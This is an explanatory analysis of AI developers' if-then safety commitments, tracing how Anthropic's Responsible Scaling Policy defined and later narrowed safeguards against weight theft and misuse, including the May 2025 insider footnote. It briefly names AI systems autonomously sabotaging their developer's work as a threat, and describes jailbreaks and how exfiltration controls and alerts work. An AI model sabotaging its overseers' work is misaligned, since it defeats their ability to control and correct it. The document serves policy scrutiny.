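# Specifying AI safeguards in advance and amending them as capability thresholds approach

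## What are the required safeguards in an if-then commitment?

In an if-then commitment, an AI developer promises that if a future model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability (the capability threshold), stated protections (the required safeguards) will be in place. The developer also promises to hold back the model's development or release until those safeguards are ready. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a voluntary policy along these lines.

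Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The trigger is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He pictures someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and he suggests a cut-off of a 10 percent chance of success. The developer should not deploy a model above that cut-off unless a determined person "would reliably fail" to get such advice from it, and should not store it unless a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain it.

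Karnofsky gives rough numbers for the trigger but not for the safeguards. He concedes that "sufficiently strong security" is hard to define, because good security consists of many practices and a weakness in one can undermine the rest.

The idea became public on 19 September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A week later METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities (then called ARC Evals), described the general scheme in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR had advised Anthropic on its policy. It wanted any such policy to state which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, what protections were needed to contain them, which tests would give early warning, how the developer would respond if protections lagged behind (with a pause, if need be), and how outsiders could check all this.

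Part of the appeal of if-then commitments was political. People who expect dangerous models soon can support them, and so can people who doubt that such models will ever come, since they expect the commitment to require little more than testing. Naming the safeguards early was also practical, because some take years to build. A developer that expects to cross a threshold in two years needs to know now what to hire for.

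### Theft and misuse

METR's own example, also about biological weapons, has two safeguards. The developer must make sure that nobody with access to the model, inside or outside the company, can get its help with a weapon, and that nobody can escape those restrictions by stealing the model.

A thief would take the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Weights cost far more to produce than to use. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 in *Securing AI Model Weights*, and put the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but this is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker might infer it from them. Filters and monitors on the developer's servers don't apply to a copy that runs elsewhere, and a little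 further training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

Developers therefore write two standards. The deployment standard covers harmful use by people who have access to the model. Its measures include training the model to refuse, scanning requests and answers with automated classifiers, and monitoring accounts for abuse. The security standard covers theft of the model's weights and tampering with them. Its measures include access controls, encryption, physical guards, and vetted software.

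The security and deployment standards also apply at different times. Weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist, so the security standard has to be in force during training. The deployment standard matters once somebody can use the model. METR therefore concluded that a developer that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even internally, while one that cannot prevent theft must secure the weights as best it can and build no more models of that kind until its security improves. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) followed the same logic and allowed training to continue if the security standard alone was met.

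Deployment and security safeguards also differ in whether their failures can be fixed. A developer can patch a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model past its protections), and Anthropic's deployment standard relies on doing so quickly, but nobody can recall stolen weights. Employees complicate the division between the two kinds of safeguards because the same person may use the model and might also try to steal it.

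Anthropic groups its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for its models when it wrote the policy, and ASL-3 was the stricter set above it. Activation is when a developer begins to apply a higher set to a model, as Anthropic did with ASL-3 in May 2025. The security and deployment standards need not rise together. Under version 2.2, a model able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher required the ASL-3 security standard and a written case about the risks of misaligned goals, but not the ASL-3 deployment standard.

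### Control lists, outcome standards and safety arguments

A developer can write a safeguard requirement in three different forms. Anthropic has used each of them for the same threat, a criminal or terrorist group that wants to steal the weights of a model useful for making weapons.

A control list names the measures to install. In the appendix to its first policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to centralised and restricted storage of sensitive weights, access through managed interfaces instead of direct downloads, controls that need more than one person's approval, and honeypots (decoys that expose intruders).

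An outcome standard names the attackers that the defences must withstand but does not prescribe the measures. In version 2.2, Anthropic undertook to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The commitment covered criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and, with a qualification in a footnote, the company's own employees. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company.

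When a commitment requires a safety argument, the developer must show, with evidence, that the risk is low enough. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says a developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. This is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and it expects to meet the recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

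Real policies mix these forms. The 2023 document also included the outcome that non-state attackers should be unlikely to succeed. Version 2.2 listed expected measures alongside its outcome, including an estimate that 5 to 10 percent of staff would work on security or something close to it. The dominant form determines what an outsider can check. When a policy mainly lists measures, an auditor can establish whether the honeypots exist, but a company could install every item on the list and still lose its weights to a competent gang. An outcome standard makes the aim clear, but no inspection can establish whether a theft that nobody has tried would fail. Such a standard also depends heavily on its list of attackers, so a developer can change how much it has promised by adding or removing a few words there.

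A safety argument is the most adaptable of the three and the hardest to hold anyone to, because somebody has to decide what counts as a strong argument. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty in version 3.4 and would like third parties to make that judgment. It still chose this form, arguing that nobody can yet specify in detail which mitigations future models will need.

### The RAND security levels

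Developers can specify the security standard using the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report. The levels, SL1 to SL5, grade the protection of model weights by the strongest attacker that a system should stop.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups pursuing a low-priority target |
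| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

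The levels are defined by outcomes, but RAND also listed controls for each. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 methods of stealing weights, and scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. A defence against a method generally first appears in the list for the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that method. Eight of the methods are probably beyond the attackers at SL1 to SL3 but within reach of those at SL4 or SL5, so a company that prepares only for criminals doesn't need to defend against them. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

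RAND's threat model includes insiders only from SL3, though RAND warned that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. Much of SL3 consists of measures against them, above all cutting the number of people with authorised access to the weights and hardening the interfaces that everyone else must use. The experts disagreed sharply about how far to cut that number. Some thought that weights could not be secure unless it fell to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible.

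The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed over details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. One view was that the SL3 measures would stop everybody, and another was that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND's wording reflects this disagreement. A system at SL1 through SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND also stated that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5.

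RAND did not present its lists as a complete standard or a compliance regime. A developer that promises "SL3" without elaboration could therefore mean either that it will install the listed measures or that it will stop the listed attackers.

RAND has since extended the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renames the 2024 levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and adds a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for the techniques and know-how behind a model. It describes the new levels as building on the old ones. Techniques and know-how are harder to guard than weights because they are in people's heads and conversations as well as on servers. A company could reasonably aim for WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its know-how.

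Other work has addressed the top level, SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND reports, proposed a national effort to reach it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes more than 50 participants from AI labs, chip providers, data centre operators and national security circles who are working on a roadmap and a standard. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of such a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which keeps RAND's term and assumes much the same attacker. None of this means that a developer has reached SL5. When Anthropic (2026) explained the third version of its policy in February 2026, it still quoted RAND's 2024 verdict to illustrate how hard its own higher levels might be to meet alone.

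### Four routes to compliance

The commitment has the form "if C, then S or H", where C is the dangerous capability, S is the required safeguards, and H is holding the model back. If tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold and the safeguards are not in place, the developer can satisfy the commitment as written by putting them in place, holding the model back, or establishing that the model lacks the capability. The developer can also rewrite the safeguard requirements.

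The purpose of an if-then commitment is to get the safeguards built. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve interim measures that were quicker to install, provided they gave the same level of assurance. These might include blocking a whole class of answers for deployment, or moving the model's weights to an isolated network for security.

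Under the same version, if interim measures fell short, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use and replace it with a weaker one, or delete its weights if the gap was in security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was met. Anthropic added that such steps should rarely be necessary.

A developer may re-examine a test and conclude that the model did not reach the threshold. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model triggered a test, training would pause while staff examined whether the test was too cautious. If it was, they would write a new test and update the policy before resuming. By version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, so uncertainty would not exempt it from the safeguards.

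The remaining option is to lower the requirement. If the developer replaces S with a weaker S′ that it already meets, it complies at once, with no new protection and no delay. The policies permit amendments with good reason, since an amendment may correct a requirement that was stricter than the risk warranted. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was "building the airplane while flying it" and expected to adjust its security procedures as it learned more. It required its board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and required changes to be recorded in the policy before they took effect. METR had asked that changes not happen "in a rushed or opaque way".

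METR also recommended an escape clause for the case where less careful rivals race ahead. A developer that invokes it has to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe. If the developer amends the requirement instead, it doesn't make that admission, and it can truthfully report afterwards that it is keeping its commitment. Anthropic amended a requirement in May 2025, when it narrowed its rule on theft by insiders eight days before it activated ASL-3.

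## How precisely were safeguards defined when the commitments were first written?

Anthropic first described its ASL-3 safeguards in September 2023, in version 1.0 of its policy. It rewrote them in October 2024 for version 2.0, which introduced the insider rule that it narrowed in May 2025. Anthropic had not activated ASL-3 for any model when it wrote either version, so both show how much a developer was willing to specify before it had to comply.

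### The 2023 list

In version 1.0, Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two. It committed to security that would make non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights and prevent states from stealing them "without significant expense". A footnote counted hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies as non-state attackers, but excluded about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state.

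An appendix gave the measures in eight short paragraphs. Some were definite enough for an auditor to check. Anthropic would enforce cryptographic signatures when deploying software, allow only approved programs on employees' computers, and limit how many queries each set of login credentials could send to a model. Other entries were so loose that it is hard to see how a company could fail to meet them. For instance, penetration testing, "diverse security experience" and funding "all should contribute". Even the definite entries lacked numbers, such as the query limit or how many people had to approve a sensitive action. Anthropic called the entries "security themes" and promised a more comprehensive list once RAND had published its report on securing weights.

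Version 1.0 did not name employees among the attackers, although Anthropic aimed several measures at them. ASL-2 included a programme to detect insider threats and restricted access to the weights to people whose jobs required it. For ASL-3, Anthropic added controls that need more than one person's approval, incentives for staff to report risks, and a dedicated red team to test for insider threats (a red team attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses). It would also share training techniques only with those who needed to know them. But Version 1.0 never stated how capable or well-placed an insider these measures had to stop. Its only passage about theft with employees' help was in the early sketch of ASL-4, which said that stealing a model should be prohibitively costly for a state even with "a significant number of employees" assisting.

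The deployment measures were more exact. World-class experts had to attack the deployed system and fail to get information that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. Anthropic expected the testing to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each topic, and the topics had to include cybersecurity and the most extreme chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The experts had to test every form of access, including any service that let customers train the model further. Anthropic would keep the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days and monitor its own staff's use as well as customers'. It would patch a dangerous jailbreak promptly, for example in half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. That deadline depends on how fast someone could turn a jailbreak into a catastrophe, and Anthropic gave no estimate of this.

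### The October 2024 rewrite

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented version 2.0 as a "more flexible and nuanced approach". The new version replaced most of the list of ASL-3 safeguard controls with two outcomes.

The deployment standard now required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question" and set out seven criteria for this. Red-teaming remained one of them, but Anthropic no longer required world-class experts to do it, and declined to specify the number of hours, the testers' level of access or the pass mark. It reasoned that a sensible pass mark would depend on factors such as how well it monitored use and how quickly it could respond to a jailbreak. The 30-day minimum for keeping records became "any necessary retention of logs".

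The security standard required the weights to be "highly protected" against most attackers. Anthropic now spelled out which ones.

| Attacker | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies | Theft should be unlikely | In scope |
| Employees | Not named as attackers, though the measures included insider controls | In scope, except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
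| State programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Theft should carry significant expense | In scope |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | Theft should carry significant expense | Out of scope |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | Left out of the non-state group | Out of scope |

Anthropic's changelog describes this as clarifying which actors were in scope. That description is fair for employees, because version 1.0 had left their position open. But the change weakened the commitment on states that target the company. Anthropic had promised to make theft expensive for them, and now promised no protection against them at ASL-3. It argued that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such attackers' ability to do harm. This is plausible for a model that helps people with basic training to make weapons, since a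 state with its own weapons programme already has better help. It is less plausible for a model that can automate AI research, which a state might well want to steal. Version 2.0 made ASL-3 security the minimum for such a model too, though Anthropic expected to require something stronger.

To show that it met the security standard, Anthropic had to model the threats, align its defences with established security frameworks, plan audits, and document how models running on a partner's systems would meet the same criteria. Many of the 2023 controls remained under the frameworks heading, but as things Anthropic "expected" to include. The only number under that heading was the staffing estimate of 5 to 10 percent. An auditor could check that figure once someone had decided which jobs count as "security-adjacent", but it measures only effort.

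Anthropic also removed two protections from ASL-2, which still applied to all its models. It had promised to monitor for large-scale abuse of its service to extract details of a model, including by distillation, in which someone trains another model to imitate it using answers collected in bulk. Anthropic explained that models under ASL-2 had not reached harmful thresholds, so a copy would not be dangerous. But Anthropic also removed the ASL-3 limit on queries per set of credentials, which would have hindered the same kind of copying.

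Anthropic said it moved from controls to outcomes so that it could adapt its safeguards "more flexibly as our understanding of risks and possible safeguards improves". After reviewing its first year under the policy, it also concluded that it needed more flexibility. It listed four areas in which it had fallen short of the letter of version 1.0, all of them concerning capability testing. For example, one round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic reported no case in which a prescribed ASL-3 safeguard had proved mistaken or wasteful, so its argument for more flexible safeguards rested on a forecast that they would need to change.

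### The non-binding plan

On the day version 2.0 of its policy took effect, Anthropic published a separate description of the ASL-3 safeguards it was planning. The description was much more detailed than the policy, but Anthropic labelled it "non-binding".

It planned four layers of protection against misuse. Access controls would adjust the protections to the type of user, and vetted partners with a beneficial purpose might get looser ones. Classifiers would scan requests and the model's answers in real time. Slower monitoring would examine conversations in more depth, perhaps with a small model passing anything suspicious to a stronger one. Finally, a rapid-response procedure would detect new jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers against them.

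The plan grouped its security measures under 17 headings, and Anthropic noted that many of the measures were already in place. Several dealt with insiders. Anthropic would introduce clearance levels and permissions specific to each role, divide its systems into compartments so that one person could reach only part of them, and give researchers tools that worked without direct access to the weights. Outside testers would simulate insider attacks. Fake model weights would serve as bait for anyone exploring systems without authorisation.

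Controls on access to the weights show how the three texts differ. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to store the weights centrally, replace downloads with managed interfaces, require approval by more than one person, and make employees aware that it monitored their interactions with the weights. An internal auditor could try to download a file, look for the second approver in the records, and ask employees whether they knew about the monitoring. The auditor could not conclude that too many people had access, because the policy set no limit.

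Version 2.0 covers access to the weights in five words, "weight access minimization and monitoring", in a list of what Anthropic expected its access controls to include. An auditor could confirm that monitoring existed, but minimisation is harder to check without a target, and RAND's experts had disagreed about whether the number of people with access needed to fall to the low tens. Anthropic had to establish that the weights were highly protected overall, and it left that decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. It committed to an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

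In the non-binding plan, Anthropic intended to eliminate persistent, high-privilege access to the weights. An employee who needed access would give a justification, obtain approval and confirm the request with a hardware authentication device. The access would be temporary and limited to the permissions needed. An auditor could compare a month of access records with those conditions and look for any remaining standing permissions. This plan is the easiest of the three texts to check, but Anthropic would not have broken a commitment by failing to carry it out.

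All these checks require access to Anthropic's systems. The public could read only what the company chose to release, which under version 2.0 would include summaries of its reports on the safeguards when it deployed a model.

### Was the new standard too vague?

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, posted on the online forum LessWrong that day, welcomed the non-binding plan and accepted that exact deployment safeguards are hard to work out in advance, but objected that the new text would do little to constrain Anthropic. In the comments, one critic compared the old and new security standards and judged the new one "very far from passing the LeCun test".

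Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, had proposed this test a month earlier in *The Checklist* (2024). The test is named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is sceptical of catastrophic risk from AI. Suppose another developer adopts Anthropic's policy as binding and puts someone in charge who thinks the safety concerns are mostly nonsense. A well-written policy should still make that developer behave safely, or at least fail in a visible and accountable way. Bowman compared this to a company that doesn't expect cyberattacks but still gets some real protection from following a common security standard.

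Under version 2.0, an indifferent manager could commission a threat model, cite the recommended frameworks, draft an audit plan and conclude that the company was highly protected. Colleagues who found this absurd would have trouble identifying a requirement the manager had violated. Version 1.0 would at least have required the manager to set up honeypots and a second approver, though it didn't guarantee that either would work well.

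Others thought that the whole policy had become too loose. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, also on LessWrong, complained that "practically nothing is predefined" and that the decisions went to a chief executive with a strong incentive to deploy. A critic from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, called the new policy weaker and vaguer than the old one and had expected it to become more specific as the technology matured. In a reply under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commenter conceded that the policy was "vaguer" but denied that version 1.0 had ever contained precisely defined safeguards. The 2023 appendix largely supports this, since it describes "themes" and lacks numbers. Another comment pointed out that Anthropic had never published the fuller list it promised, although RAND's report had come out in May 2024.

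A different defence was that version 2.0 was more specific where it mattered most. One commenter argued that it defined much better what Anthropic had to defend against and how it should validate its defences, because it named groups of attackers where version 1.0 referred to "non-state actors". Version 1.0 was somewhat more specific than this suggests, since its footnote already named hackers, terrorists and industrial spies. The actual changes were that version 2.0 explicitly included employees and distinguished targeted from untargeted state attacks. The same commenter agreed that version 2.0 would fail the LeCun test, because its guidance on auditing was imprecise.

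This reply persuaded the critic who had invoked the LeCun test. In an edit to the original comment, the critic still wished that strong commitments to particular measures were best, but no longer thought so, because nobody knew which measures would matter and a developer bound to the wrong ones would waste resources. The critic now favored committing to a process, and thought a strong version of this would need external auditing. Bowman had described the same trade-off in *The Checklist*: a policy that is too vague builds little trust, while one that is too detailed too early commits the company to "needless costly busywork".

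The argument that Anthropic knew too little to specify safeguards in advance is more convincing for deployment than for security. In 2024 the classifiers and rapid-response procedures were still under development, and a list written a year earlier could easily have named the wrong ones. But Bowman himself wrote that ASL-3 security was "not a huge departure from familiar industry best practices". Anthropic also knew which security controls it favoured, because it published a list of them under 17 headings the same day. It could have committed to those controls while allowing itself to substitute measures that gave equal assurance. Version 2.0 already allowed such substitutions for interim measures.

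People also disagreed about whether outside auditors could have made up for the vagueness. In the LessWrong discussion, an Anthropic employee knew of no third party able to carry out a strong audit and called the idea "a fabricated option". A participant from METR agreed that METR was short of capacity but thought the bigger obstacle was whether labs would share access and information. They were mainly discussing tests for dangerous capabilities. Security audits are more established, and Anthropic expected to use independent experts for its own, but version 2.0 did not require it to share the findings with anyone except management.

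Critics also doubted that Anthropic would have to do anything new to meet the staffing estimate. The company had reported in May 2024 that around 8 percent of its employees already worked in security-adjacent areas, well within the range it expected to need for ASL-3.

Anthropic next revised the policy on 31 March 2025, with version 2.1. It did not change the ASL-3 deployment and security standards. It added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, but left the ASL-4 safeguards for that threshold to a future update. It also split the threshold for automating AI research in two. Anthropic now required ASL-3 security at the lower threshold, reached by a model able to replace an entry-level researcher, and did not repeat its earlier expectation that something stronger would be necessary. It did not amend the footnote on insiders until six weeks later.

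## What did Anthropic change eight days before it activated ASL-3?

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic rewrote a footnote in its policy, which meant that ASL-3 security had to protect the model weights against fewer of its own employees. Eight days later, the day it published *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for it. All its earlier models had been released under weaker safeguards, so this was the first time Anthropic had to meet the standard it had been describing since 2023.

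### The old and new footnotes

The footnote qualifies the words "internal employees" in the list of attackers that the security standard covers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, Anthropic promised to "mitigate most insider risk". It excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", presumably skilled employees working for a foreign government or under pressure from one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised to mitigate "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

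The March rule left out only employees who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. The May rule also leaves out employees who meet just one of those conditions, and it drops the word "highly".

In May, Anthropic also defined "sophisticated" by an insider's access. It had left the word undefined in March, when most readers would have taken it to describe skill. A basic insider does not have persistent or time-limited access to "systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access. A new engineer who can log in to a training cluster is therefore a sophisticated insider even if they know little about security, while a skilled hacker in the sales team may be a basic one.

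Anthropic did not say which systems it meant. Any computer that trains or runs a model has to load the model's weights, so the phrase could cover the training clusters, the servers that handle customer requests and the machines researchers use for experiments. It could also mean only the much smaller set of systems from which someone could copy the weights.

The words "can request" widen the exclusion further, because they cover employees who have never used such a system but are entitled to ask for access. On a literal reading, these employees fit both definitions, since they do not yet have access. The exclusion presumably prevails, because otherwise there would have been little point in mentioning requests.

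Anthropic left the rest of the security standard unchanged. Version 2.2 still lists employees among the attackers, and its opening summary still describes the aim as protection "against non-state attackers". The change appears only in a footnote, so the commitment in the main text is the same in May as in March.

### Who moved out of scope

Three hypothetical employees show the effect. A payroll clerk has no access to the relevant systems and no right to request it, but hopes to steal the weights and sell them to a criminal group. A research engineer has the same plan and can request a few hours' access to fix a failed training run. A receptionist has no access either, but a foreign intelligence service is blackmailing him into helping it obtain the weights.

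| Employee | Version 2.1 (March 2025) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk acting for money | In scope | In scope |
| Research engineer acting for money | In scope | Out of scope |
| Receptionist blackmailed by a foreign state | Unclear | Out of scope |

The change matters most for the research engineer. She has no connection to any state, so the March exclusion did not apply to her. Anthropic might have argued that she fell outside "most insider risk", but it would have had to make that argument. The May change excluded her by definition, whatever her motive or skill.

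It was already unclear whether Anthropic had promised to protect against the receptionist. The March footnote excluded state-compromised insiders only if they were highly sophisticated, which he is not. But the main text of both versions also excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and gave "insider compromise" as an example of how they might do it. So for state-compromised insiders, the amendment mostly resolved an inconsistency. The new exclusion of people with access, whoever they work for, did reduce what Anthropic had promised.

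The exclusion concerns employees who steal, so a criminal gang that hacks the engineer's laptop is still in scope. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), the report that accompanied the release, lists six routes an attacker might take, starting with compromising employees' devices. The others are going through suppliers, attacking physically, attacking cloud systems, turning limited access into wider access, and removing the data itself. The report lists basic insiders as in scope and sophisticated insiders as out of scope, with a footnote referring readers to version 2.2 for the distinction.

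### The published reasons

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog on the last page of version 2.2. It claimed that the capabilities and threats behind the ASL-3 security standard "do not warrant protection against either group", then gave a separate reason for each of the two thresholds that require the standard.

CBRN-3 is the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons. Anthropic wrote that the threat at this threshold involves "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models", which it considered more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a prompting strategy that reliably defeats a model's protections) than from theft. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, too few to change the risk much.

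The argument applies if the worry is that many amateurs will each have a small chance of succeeding. The risk then depends mostly on how many of them can use the model without its protections. Anyone with an account can use a jailbreak posted online, but a stolen copy is useful only to people who can obtain it and have the hardware to run it.

Anthropic wrote that the threats at AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, consist of "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" and "generally do not depend on model weight theft". A model sabotaging its developer's work would already be running inside the company, so a defence against copying its weights would not stop it.

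Critics disputed both reasons. Anthropic needed both because the CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4 thresholds share one security standard, so any change to it applies to both. Only CBRN-3 was at issue when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. As late as February 2026, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed AI R&D-4.

On the web page where it tracks the policy, Anthropic described version 2.2 as "a minor revision, amending a footnote". It stated the old and new exclusions correctly there, referred readers to the changelog and linked to a marked-up comparison with the previous version. It did not explain on the page or in the changelog why it had changed its view of insiders six weeks after publishing version 2.1, or mention that a release under the amended standard was imminent.

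### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3

Anthropic had been preparing for the activation since it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Claude Opus 4. It had judged that model far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2 protections, but had seen some improvement on tests that stand in for parts of making a biological weapon. According to its activation report, it then decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model whether or not they proved necessary. It wanted to have them ready before a model required them, and to start finding their faults early.

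Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the new models reports stronger performance on tasks about acquiring viruses and more worrying behaviour in sessions with expert testers. Several outside testers said the model performed "qualitatively differently" from any they had tried before. One internal team wrote up the evidence, another criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

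Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3, but it had not confirmed this either. It called the activation a "precautionary, provisional action" and said it might return to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. It ruled out any need for ASL-4, and it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 on the same day.

Perrigo's article in TIME, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, making the same distinction. Kaplan did not claim to know that the model was dangerous, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". He said the model had performed significantly better than Google search or earlier models in trials that compared novices using it with novices using other tools.

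The "precautionary" safeguards were mandatory, because under version 2.2 this uncertainty was enough to require ASL-3. The amended footnote therefore determined what Anthropic had to achieve for a model it was about to sell. According to Perrigo, the company was still finalising its safety measures earlier that month.

### The security controls

To meet the security standard, Anthropic had to argue in an internal report that its defences were good enough against every attacker in scope. After 14 May, that scope included the payroll clerk but not the research engineer. Anthropic assessed its controls against the May wording and did not say in its public report whether they would also have met the March wording. Several of the controls would still hinder the engineer.

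Anthropic added more than 100 new security controls to those it already had under ASL-2, and the activation report describes a selection of them. Most of the security controls follow practices that other security-conscious companies already use. Anthropic also introduced classifiers against misuse, which belong to the deployment standard.

Two-party control is the most direct obstacle to an insider with access. A second person approves each request and permission expires automatically, which closely follows the access rules in Anthropic's non-binding plan of October 2024. The research engineer would need an accomplice or a careless approver, and she would leave a record of her request. But a plausible request to fix a training run might well succeed, giving her legitimate access until the permission expired.

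The control also resembles the kind of access described in the new definition of a sophisticated insider, which can include someone able to "request time-limited access". An employee who needs a colleague's permission to access the weights is better controlled than one who can open them at will, but both are out of scope.

Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights, a measure it considered more experimental than the others. The weights of a large model take up a lot of storage, so a low enough limit makes them slow to steal. At one megabyte per second, for instance, copying out a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days, which would give the company time to notice and block the transfer. (These figures are illustrative, as Anthropic published neither its limits nor the size of its models.) The limit would slow an insider as much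 as an outsider, because it applies no matter who sends the data.

In May 2025 Anthropic still called these limits "preliminary". It expected them to become strict enough "over time" that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken into its systems. It said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

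Software allowlisting permits only approved programs to run on company devices. Anthropic valued it mainly as a defence against malicious software on employees' laptops, and it is probably the least useful of these controls against the research engineer. It would stop her from installing an unapproved copying tool, but she may be able to make the copy with the approved tools she uses every day.

Stricter rules for changing code would hinder her more. Anthropic required extra reviews for some changes to the code that handles the weights and security systems, assigned the most sensitive parts to designated teams, and required a cryptographic signature on every change. If she hid a few lines that sent the weights elsewhere, a reviewer might spot them, and the signature would identify her as their author. To save its engineers' time, Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes, especially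 to less sensitive files.

The remaining measures include central logs, decoys and automatic alerts for unusual activity. They can catch insiders as well as outsiders, although an employee who knows the systems well may know which alerts to avoid. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some gaps remained when it activated ASL-3, and employees with access are most likely to know where they are.

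Anthropic also reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, which it counted as meeting its estimate of 5 to 10 percent. A year earlier, the figure was about 8 percent. Anthropic did not explain the difference, which could reflect faster hiring elsewhere in the company or a different way of counting.

Outside auditors had examined an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested what Anthropic called important improvements. Anthropic did not publish their findings. When it announced the activation, it promised to keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats", but set no date or target.

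## Was the narrower insider rule justified, and whom does it cover?

Anthropic defended the May 2025 amendment by arguing that theft by employees with access adds little risk at either of the thresholds that require ASL-3 security. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, disputed this on 23 May, the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. He welcomed the new protections but objected that a company should not weaken a requirement at the last minute to meet it.

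Greenblatt also doubted that the change was minor. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees could get access to "systems that process model weights". He guessed that the phrase covered anyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which might be a large share of the technical staff. Anthropic gave no number in the amendment or in the report on its new safeguards.

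### Theft at the weapons threshold

At CBRN-3, the weapons threshold, Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give many people access to an unguarded model. Greenblatt replied that a thief need not be interested in weapons. As models become more valuable, more people will have other reasons to steal one, and the stolen copy could then spread widely. That copy could also become more dangerous as people find better ways to draw out its abilities.

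This weakens Anthropic's argument that few employees are in a position to steal a model. Having few potential thieves makes theft less likely but does not limit the damage, because one leaked copy can serve any number of users. In its activation report, Anthropic warned that stolen weights could allow the "persistent and unfettered access" on which its weapons scenarios depend. Version 2.2 of the policy also noted that a model might be unable to pass the misuse tests if its weights were released.

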